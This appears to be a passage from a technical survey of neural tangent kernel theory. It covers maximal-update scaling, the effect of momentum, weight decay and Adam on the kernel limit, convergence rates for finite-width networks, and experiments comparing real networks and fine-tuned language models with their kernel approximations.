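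The second task used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The network is given one example of each of five characters and must then classify new examples of them. Training searches for initial weights that adapt to such a task in a few SGD steps. The kernel limit of a linear network reached 41.7% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. The linear network's maximal-update limit did much better and also beat the kernel limits of a ReLU network, so learning features helped more on this task than adding a nonlinearity.

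### Maximal-update scaling since then

The main practical use of maximal-update scaling is to choose training settings. If networks of different widths approach a common limit, the best learning rate for a small network should also suit a large one. *σTransfer* (2026) describes a 2021 demonstration in which Yang and others tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used its settings to train a 6.7-billion-parameter language model. The search took about 7% of the compute of one pretraining run.

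A common limit makes learning rate transfer across widths plausible but doesn't prove it, because the best learning rate could converge slowly or not at all as width grows. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), Hayou gave the first formal proof of such transfer in 2026, for linear networks.

Much recent work derives the rules for new architectures. Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GQA-μP*, derive them for grouped-query attention, where several query heads share one set of keys and values. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) derives them for mixture-of-experts models in which the number of experts stays fixed as the width grows. For networks with several parallel paths, *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) limits the average movement instead of requiring every layer to move by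 order 1.

The practical results are mixed. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) compared four model sizes from about 10 million to 500 million parameters. Across these sizes, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 2 under maximal-update scaling and about 5 under the default, but the default reached a lower loss at every size. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) found that changing only the learning rate of the layer that turns tokens into vectors made settings transfer about as well under the standard parametrisation as under maximal-update scaling.

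Transfer also has limits. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that it works mainly early in training unless weight decay is adjusted too. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), which applies the method to networks used in physics, transfers learning rates but not regularisation settings.

### Momentum and weight decay

For plain SGD, the batch size and a preset learning-rate schedule don't essentially change the reduction to a fixed kernel, but momentum and weight decay do. In 2021, Yang and Littwin pointed out that Tensor Programs can express both, but that the kernel then generally changes from step to step.

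SGD with momentum moves the weights along a running sum of gradients, in which a gradient from $k$ steps ago has weight $\beta^k$. Under the NTK parametrisation the gradients of the output still keep their initial inner products, so the limit is

$$\mathring f_{t+1}(x)-\mathring f_t(x)=-\eta\sum_{s=0}^{t}\beta^{\,t-s}\,\mathring\chi_s\,\mathring K(x,x_s).$$

The infinite-width NTK in this equation is fixed, but the relation between the current loss derivative and the change in the output is not, because earlier examples keep contributing.

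In the earlier example, with labels 1 and $-1$, a kernel value of 0.5 between the two inputs and a learning rate of 0.5, a step on $x_1$ moves the outputs to 0.5 and 0.25. A plain SGD step on $x_2$ then moves them to 0.1875 and $-0.375$. With momentum $\beta=0.5$, the second step also repeats half of the first, so the outputs end at 0.4375 and $-0.25$. Describing this second step as an ordinary kernel step on $x_2$ alone would require a kernel value of 0.1 instead of 0.5 between the inputs, and 0.8 instead of 1 between $x_2$ and itself, and the next step would require different values again.

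Weight decay changes the NTK. It multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step, so over time the initial weights shrink by some factor $\rho$. This shrinkage is large enough to affect the kernel, even though the weight changes caused by the data are still too small to do so. In a ReLU network with $L$ hidden layers and no biases, the gradient for each layer scales with the product of the weights in the other $L$ layers, so the kernel is multiplied by $\rho^{2L}$. With a decay of 0.1% per step, 500 steps reduce the kernel to 37% of its initial size with one hidden layer and to 5% with three. For other activation functions, the kernel's shape can change as well as its size. Penalising the weights' distance from their initial values, rather than from zero, avoids this problem.

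### Adam and other adaptive optimisers

Adam, the usual optimiser for large language models, divides a running average of each parameter's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Its first step is close to taking the sign of each gradient. Yang and Littwin (2023) study any optimiser that computes each parameter's update by applying a function $Q$ to that parameter's current and past gradients. For SGD, $Q$ returns the current gradient.

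The earlier Tensor Programs language couldn't express this because it relied on matrix gradients being sums of outer products, and applying a nonlinear $Q$ to every entry destroys that structure. The extended language adds an instruction for nonlinear outer products and has a new Master Theorem. Unlike the 2021 theorem, the new one gives a convergence rate. If the program's initial scalars converge quickly enough, all its scalars come within $1/\sqrt n$ of their limits, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of $n$.

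The NTK parametrisation needs an adjustment so that $Q$ receives inputs of order 1 at every width. For a middle matrix, the gradient is multiplied by $n$ before $Q$ and the learning rate is divided by $n$, which makes no difference for SGD. The outputs then satisfy

$$\mathring f_{t+1}-\mathring f_t=-\eta\,\mathcal K_Q(\mathring\chi_t),$$

where $\mathring\chi_t$ lists the loss derivatives for the whole batch. If $Q$ uses past gradients, as Adam does, $\mathcal K_Q$ also takes all the earlier loss derivatives. The hidden features stay fixed and the change in the output is still proportional to $\eta$, but $\mathcal K_Q$ is generally not linear in the loss derivatives. A middle matrix contributes

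$$\mathbb E\Big[d(x)\,z(x)\;Q\Big(\sum_b\mathring\chi_b\,d(x_b)\,z(x_b)\Big)\Big]$$

to $\mathcal K_Q$ at input $x$. Here $z$ is the activation of a random unit below the matrix, $d$ is the scaled gradient at an independent random unit above it, and the sum runs over the batch. If $Q$ is the identity, the expectation splits into one kernel term per example. Otherwise it usually doesn't.

With the sign function and a batch of one, the sign of the product is the product of the signs, so

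$$\mathring f_{t+1}(x)-\mathring f_t(x)=-\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(\mathring\chi_t)\,K_{\text{sign}}(x,x_t),$$

and the middle matrix's share of $K_{\text{sign}}$ is $\mathbb E[d(x)\operatorname{sign}d(x_t)]\;\mathbb E[z(x)\operatorname{sign}z(x_t)]$. This function is fixed, but it needn't be symmetric in its two inputs, so it isn't a true kernel. An error of 0.01 produces the same step as an error of 10, just as SGD on absolute error would. The jump in the sign function also causes the same technical problem as absolute error, so the theorem itself covers a smooth version, $g/\sqrt{g^2+\varepsilon^2}$.

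Larger batches break even this simple form. Suppose only the readout trains, and the last hidden values at two inputs are jointly normal with variance 1 and covariance 0.5. A hand calculation gives these changes in the output at $x_1$, in units of $\eta$, with both optimisers using the summed loss:

| Loss derivatives at $x_1$, $x_2$ | SGD | Sign of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| $-1$, 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
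| $-2$, 0 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 0, $-1$ | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| $-1$, $-1$ | 1.50 | 0.69 |

With SGD, the last row is the sum of the first and third, but with the sign rule it is smaller than the first row alone. Batch size therefore matters for the sign rule even when the steps are tiny, whereas many tiny SGD steps on single examples add up to the same update as full-batch descent.

Yang and Littwin proved that, after the change of optimiser, a fully connected network with smooth ReLU-like activations still either learns features or follows a fixed rule given by an equation of this kind, never both. This holds for every stable, non-trivial scaling that also keeps the inputs to $Q$ at order 1. Pretraining remains useless in the second case.

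They also remark that Adam's largest stable learning rate under the standard parametrisation is of order $1/n$, and that ordinary networks learn features at this rate, unlike with SGD. The hidden values move by order 1, because each of a unit's $n$ incoming weights changes by about $\eta/n$ whatever the size of its gradient, and the effects of these changes add up rather than cancel. But the changes in the hidden values are also aligned with the readout weights, which are of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the output changes by order $\sqrt n$, which violates their own stability condition. Keeping the outputs bounded would take a rate of order $n^{-3/2}$, and by their theorem the features then stay fixed. Whether a wide network trained by Adam in the standard parametrisation learns features therefore depends on whether training still works when the outputs grow with width.

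## How closely do real networks of finite width follow the kernel?

Theorem 5.3 gives no rate of convergence, but later proofs show that the typical gap between a network and its kernel limit is about one over the square root of the width, for fixed data and a fixed training time. In experiments, networks followed the kernel closely when they were very wide and trained with small learning rates. Under more ordinary conditions, their kernels changed and they usually learned better than the kernel did.

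### Rates before training

Because the limit starts from a random function, most of these results compare distributions, usually by the quadratic Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest root-mean-square gap that can be achieved by pairing random draws of the network's output with random draws of the limit.

In July 2026, Agazzi and colleagues proved a bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ in this distance for untrained networks with Lipschitz functions. The averages $h\cdot h'/n$, which make up the covariance of the initial Gaussian process, have errors of the same order. A restricted extension of the bound also allows attention-type layers. Yang's Master Theorem covers many more functions but gives no rate.

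The Lipschitz condition excludes backpropagation, because the backward pass multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and the slope of a product is unbounded. The theorem therefore gives a convergence rate for the random function at initialization, but not for the NTK.

The constant in such bounds can also depend on the number of inputs $N$. Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, showed that for one hidden layer and a polynomial activation, an earlier bound of this kind scales as $\sqrt{N/n}$. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the bound would fall below 0.1 only at widths above 6 million, ignoring other constants. It covers the error over all inputs together, and the error per input is still of order $1/\sqrt n$ for any $N$.

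### Rates for trained networks

In 2019, Lee and colleagues proved that a fully connected network of width $n$ stays within order $1/\sqrt n$ of its linearised version throughout training. The result covers full-batch gradient descent on the squared loss, with a learning rate below 2 divided by the sum of the kernel matrix's largest and smallest eigenvalues. Lee and colleagues don't specify how the constant in the bound depends on the data or the depth.

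Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, gave a more explicit bound for one hidden layer, gradient flow and the squared loss. At any single test input, the squared distance between the network's output at time $t$ and its Gaussian limit is at most

$$r\left(\frac{a_1\log n}{\lambda_{\min}^3\,n\,n_0}+\frac{a_2\,n_0\,(1+t^8)}{\lambda_{\min}^{\,r}\,n^{r/4}}\right).$$

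Here $n_0$ is the input dimension, $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are constants that don't depend on the width or the time. $r$ can be 5 or more, as long as the network is wide enough for the chosen $r$. The activation function must be bounded and smooth, which excludes ReLU, although the researchers expect the result to hold for ReLU too.

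The first term gives a typical gap of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, which is about 0.08 at width 1,000 and 0.03 at width 10,000, up to constants. The second term comes from rare initialisations for which the proof gives little control over the kernel matrix. A larger $r$ makes this term shrink faster with width, so the bound covers training times that grow like any fixed power of $n$. It doesn't cover unlimited training time, and Mosig García and colleagues don't know whether the factor $t^8$ is necessary.

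They tested the prediction by training 10,000 networks on a single example at each of several widths from 2 to 256. The distance to the Gaussian limit fell roughly as a power of the width.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, extended explicit bounds to deep fully connected networks and to SGD. They freeze the readout, start the network at zero and use the squared loss. After $T$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, the mean squared gap between the network and kernel gradient descent is at most of order

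$$\frac{C^L d\,(\eta T)^4}{n}\ \text{ for full-batch descent,}\qquad \frac{C^L d\,(\eta T)^5}{n}+\eta\ \text{ for SGD,}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers, $d$ is the input dimension and $C$ depends on the activation.

The extra $\eta$ term for SGD doesn't shrink with width, but this doesn't contradict Theorem 5.3. Zhou and colleagues compare SGD with full-batch kernel descent, so the term measures the noise from sampling examples. Yang and Littwin's recursion uses the examples in the same order as the network, so both have the same sampling noise.

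These bounds require very large widths. Even if $C^Ld$ were 1, a run with $\eta T=10$ would need a width of 10 million to bring the width-dependent term for SGD below 0.01. Zhou and colleagues also prove that under SGD, prediction error on new data falls at the best possible rate, but in one standard case the proof requires the width to grow as the cube of the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, that is a billion units per layer, ignoring constant factors. The proofs need these widths, but real networks may follow the kernel at much smaller ones.

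No comparable explicit bound exists for trained convolutional, recurrent or attention networks. Yang and Littwin's 2023 Master Theorem appears to give a rate close to $1/\sqrt n$ for any architecture with smooth enough functions and a fixed number of steps. But nobody has worked out how its constants depend on the architecture, the data or the training time, so we can't use it to calculate how wide a given network must be to follow the kernel closely.

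### Finite-width corrections

Another approach is to calculate how a finite network's kernel differs from the limit. It differs in its average over initialisations, its random variation around that average, and its movement during training.

The random variation is usually the largest of these. The kernel at initialisation is built from averages over $n$ units, so its standard deviation is of order $1/\sqrt n$.

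The kernel's mean differs from its infinite-width value by only order $1/n$. With one hidden layer it doesn't differ at all, because the kernel is an average of independent terms. With two hidden layers, the mean square of the first layer's activations, $q$, fluctuates randomly by order $1/\sqrt n$, and the second layer's response depends nonlinearly on $q$. To first order these fluctuations average out, but the curvature of the response leaves a shift proportional to the variance of $q$, which is of order $1/n$.

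In a hand calculation for a sine network with two hidden layers, the readout contributes 0.289 to the kernel between an input of length 1 and itself in the infinite-width limit.

| Width | Shift in the average | Typical random deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.0005 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | −0.000005 | 0.0033 |

For ReLU, the mean square of the second layer's activations is exactly proportional to $q$, so there is no curvature and no shift. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2026), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, proved that the average NTK between an input and itself does not shift in fully connected networks of any depth, for every activation function with $\phi(\lambda z)=\lambda\phi(z)$ for positive $\lambda$. The average NTK between different inputs does shift.

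Calculating these corrections for deep networks takes a lot of algebra, because fluctuations in one layer's hidden values and kernels affect those in the next. Guillen and colleagues simplified the work with Feynman diagrams, which particle physicists use to organise the terms of similar expansions. Each diagram stands for one term. Five diagrams are enough to calculate the correction to the average NTK at each layer from quantities in the layer below.

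Simulations tested the result on fully connected networks with GELU activations, estimating the average NTK at the fourth layer from 100,000 random networks. The infinite-width kernel with its $1/n$ correction closely matched these estimates from a width of about 20, so the average kernel is easy to predict even for narrow networks. The simulations only cover initialisation, though, and a single network's kernel can be much further from the limit than the average over many networks.

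The third difference, the kernel's movement during training, can also be as small as order $1/n$. In the one-hidden-layer network with a frozen readout, a training step moves hidden value $i$ in proportion to $v_i/\sqrt n$. The kernel weights each unit by $v_i^2$, so to first order its change is an average of terms proportional to $v_i^3/\sqrt n$. These terms have random signs, so averaging them contributes a second factor of $1/\sqrt n$.

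Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers of various widths $n$ on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps of full-batch gradient descent. Their theory bounds the relative change in the kernel by order $1/\sqrt n$, but the measured change was closer to $1/n$.

Their trained networks also followed the empirical kernel at initialisation more closely than they followed the infinite-width NTK, as one would expect if the kernel starts about $1/\sqrt n$ away from its limit and then moves by only about $1/n$. A comparison with the linearised network, which uses the empirical kernel, therefore tests only whether the kernel stays fixed, not whether it started near its limit.

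### Comparisons from 2019 to 2023

Lee and colleagues found that networks closely matched their linearised versions in several settings. They trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers of width 2,048 by full-batch gradient descent on 256 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, and its outputs, loss and even individual weights followed the linearised predictions. They also trained a residual network with 1,024 channels in every layer on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using SGD with momentum. Its loss and accuracy curves stayed close to those of the linearised network.

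They concluded that a surprising number of realistic networks might be in the kernel regime. However, they chose learning rates small enough for training to resemble gradient flow, and their residual network was wider than usual. They also found that the error grew with dataset size, so larger datasets required wider networks to keep it from growing. With cross-entropy loss, agreement could become much worse late in training.

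Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, studied more ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using SGD with momentum and a standard learning-rate schedule. Their main network was ResNet20, a 20-layer residual network that usually has only 16 to 64 channels per layer. The kernel changed rapidly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), then kept changing at a slower, steady rate.

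To test whether these changes were useful, they trained the full network for some number of epochs, linearised it, and then trained only the linearised version. Linearising at initialisation gives the ordinary kernel method. Linearising after three or four epochs instead cut the test error by at least a factor of three. Linearising after 30 to 90 epochs did about as well as training the full network for 200, so most of the benefit of a changing kernel came early.

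The kernel limit is often stated for small learning rates, so large training steps could have caused the whole gap. Fort and colleagues tested this by continuing to train the full network at the lowest learning rate that still converged within 1,000 epochs. It still beat the linearised network if the switch came in the first few epochs, so small steps alone didn't put these networks in the kernel regime.

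Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured how fast the test error falls as the number of training examples $N$ grows. They fitted the error with a constant times $N^{-\beta}$, so a larger exponent $\beta$ means the error falls faster as data is added. The task was to tell dogs from horses in synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. Width here means the number of channels in the first layer of a convolutional network. The last column follows from the exponent.

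| Method | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network, width 16 | 0.276 | 12 times as much |
| Network, width 64 | 0.307 | 10 times as much |
| Network, width 1,024 | 0.279 | 12 times as much |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Empirical kernel at initialisation, width 64 | 0.185 | 42 times as much |

A difference in exponents is more serious than a few points of accuracy, because the gap keeps widening with more data. The difference also remained when the optimiser was changed. The width-64 network's exponent was 0.262 with a learning rate ten times lower and 0.294 with full-batch descent. Catapults did not cause the difference, because all the learning rates in the main comparison were low enough for kernel training to converge.

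These results need not contradict those of Lee and colleagues, because a network can closely match the loss curve of its linearised version on one dataset and still improve more than that version when given more data. Vyas and colleagues also point out that the kernel limit applies when the width is much larger than the number of examples, whereas most networks in use are trained on far more examples than they have units per layer.

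Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested two conditions from a theorem about natural gradient descent, a method that uses curvature information. The conditions are that the kernel matrix has a positive smallest eigenvalue and that the gradients hardly change within a certain distance of the initial weights. Both hold at infinite width.

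In a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with 16 training examples, the smallest eigenvalue rose sharply at a width of about 500, but the condition on the gradients failed at every width up to 10 million. The condition also failed for deeper networks. For a wide residual network on 400 CIFAR-10 images, it failed by many orders of magnitude, and using more images made the failure worse.

This is limited evidence against the kernel regime. Wenger and colleagues moved the weights in random directions, by a distance taken from the theorem, and didn't measure the gradients during training. The theorem's threshold is also strict. For ReLU, the theoretical bound on the change in the gradients shrinks only like $n^{-1/6}$, so reducing it tenfold requires a network a million times wider. A network can fail this test and still follow its kernel closely during ordinary training. The experiment does show that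 guarantees that rely on the condition may not apply at any practical width.

Tests from 2025 and 2026 by Mosig García and colleagues and by Guillen and colleagues support the predicted behaviour in simple fully connected networks. Classification experiments from the same period by Yu and colleagues and by Plenk and colleagues suggest that the loss and the length of training can matter as much as the width.

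### Fine-tuning language models

Developers often adapt a large language model to a task by fine-tuning, or training it further on a small dataset. Theorem 5.3 doesn't apply to fine-tuning because the starting weights come from earlier training and are not independent random draws. The averages in the proof therefore need not converge to their predicted values. In particular, the starting kernel depends on what the model has already learned, so it isn't the infinite-width NTK.

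The empirical kernel at the pretrained weights may stay nearly fixed during fine-tuning, because a good pretrained model needs only small changes. Similarly, Fort and colleagues found that a network linearised partway through training did far better than one linearised at the start. Fine-tuning with a fixed kernel can therefore use features from pretraining, unlike in Yang and Hu's infinite-width kernel regime, where pretraining has no effect.

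In 2022, Malladi and colleagues extended the theory to pretrained starting weights. They proved that fine-tuning can follow a fixed kernel, even in transformers, if the task comes with a suitable prompt. For example, adding "It was ___" to each film review turns classifying the reviews into a fill-in-the-blank question. A pretrained model already gives sensible words some probability, so it has less to learn. Malladi and colleagues also bounded the difference between the kernel of full fine-tuning and that of LoRA, which trains only low-rank additions to the weight matrices.

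Their experiments found that fine-tuning doesn't always follow the kernel, as Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, point out. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues therefore penalise the distance from the pretrained weights, as Plenk and colleagues did for random starting weights, with a coefficient $\lambda$. For the squared loss, they show that the weights move at most

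$$2\,G\,E_0\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda},$$

where $G$ bounds how fast the outputs change with the weights and $E_0$ is the size of the initial error. Without the penalty, the bound grows in proportion to the training time $t$. With $\lambda=0.1$, it never exceeds its unpenalised value at time 10.

The bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linearised version still grows with training time, so it can't guarantee that a long run stays close to the kernel. It is positive even for a model that is exactly linear in its weights, where the true gap is zero. Too strong a penalty hurts performance because it stops the model from adapting.

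In their experiments with LoRA, the eigenvalues of the kernel before fine-tuning were strongly correlated with how well the model performed afterwards, at least when linearisation was a good description. The eigenvalues could therefore help choose which layers to train, even if the kernel doesn't predict every output correctly.

Other work gives similar evidence. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) bounds the change in the kernel for large but finite hidden dimensions. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) supports its kernel analysis with an empirical check on LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. All of this work concerns training that starts near a good solution, so it is not evidence that pretraining followed a fixed kernel.

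### Too narrow, or scaled differently?

Practical networks may depart from a fixed kernel because they are too narrow, or because their weights and learning rates scale with width in a way that prevents kernel behavior at any width. One can tell which by widening a network while keeping its scaling rule.

Vyas and colleagues did this in the NTK parametrisation, where theory guarantees that the network approaches its kernel. With 4,000 training images, the network's test error first fell with width and then rose towards the error of the infinite-width NTK. The effect was stronger in a second task, telling odd from even house numbers with 1,000 training images, where they could train networks up to width 4,096. The first explanation is therefore correct for these networks. They beat the kernel because they are too narrow to behave like it, and widening them removes the advantage.

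Under maximal-update scaling, the second explanation is correct, because the kernel keeps changing during training at any width. Consistent with this, Yang and Hu's word-analogy networks improved as they got wider.

Whether networks in the standard parametrisation follow the kernel depends on the learning rate. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) notes that kernel analyses usually require a rate inversely proportional to the width, but the best rates that Haas and colleagues measured shrink more slowly as width grows. If people tune the learning rate at each width, these networks therefore need not approach the kernel regime as they get wider. This favours the second explanation for much of current practice, but only indirectly, because the evidence comes from learning rates rather than measurements of the kernel.

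A more direct test would measure how far the hidden values move at several widths. Theory predicts that, as width increases from 64 to 4,096, the movement shrinks by a factor of 8 in the NTK parametrisation and does not shrink under maximal-update scaling. The two explanations are hard to separate for the intermediate scalings that Yang and Littwin describe, because a network can have a fixed-kernel limit that no practical width would reach.
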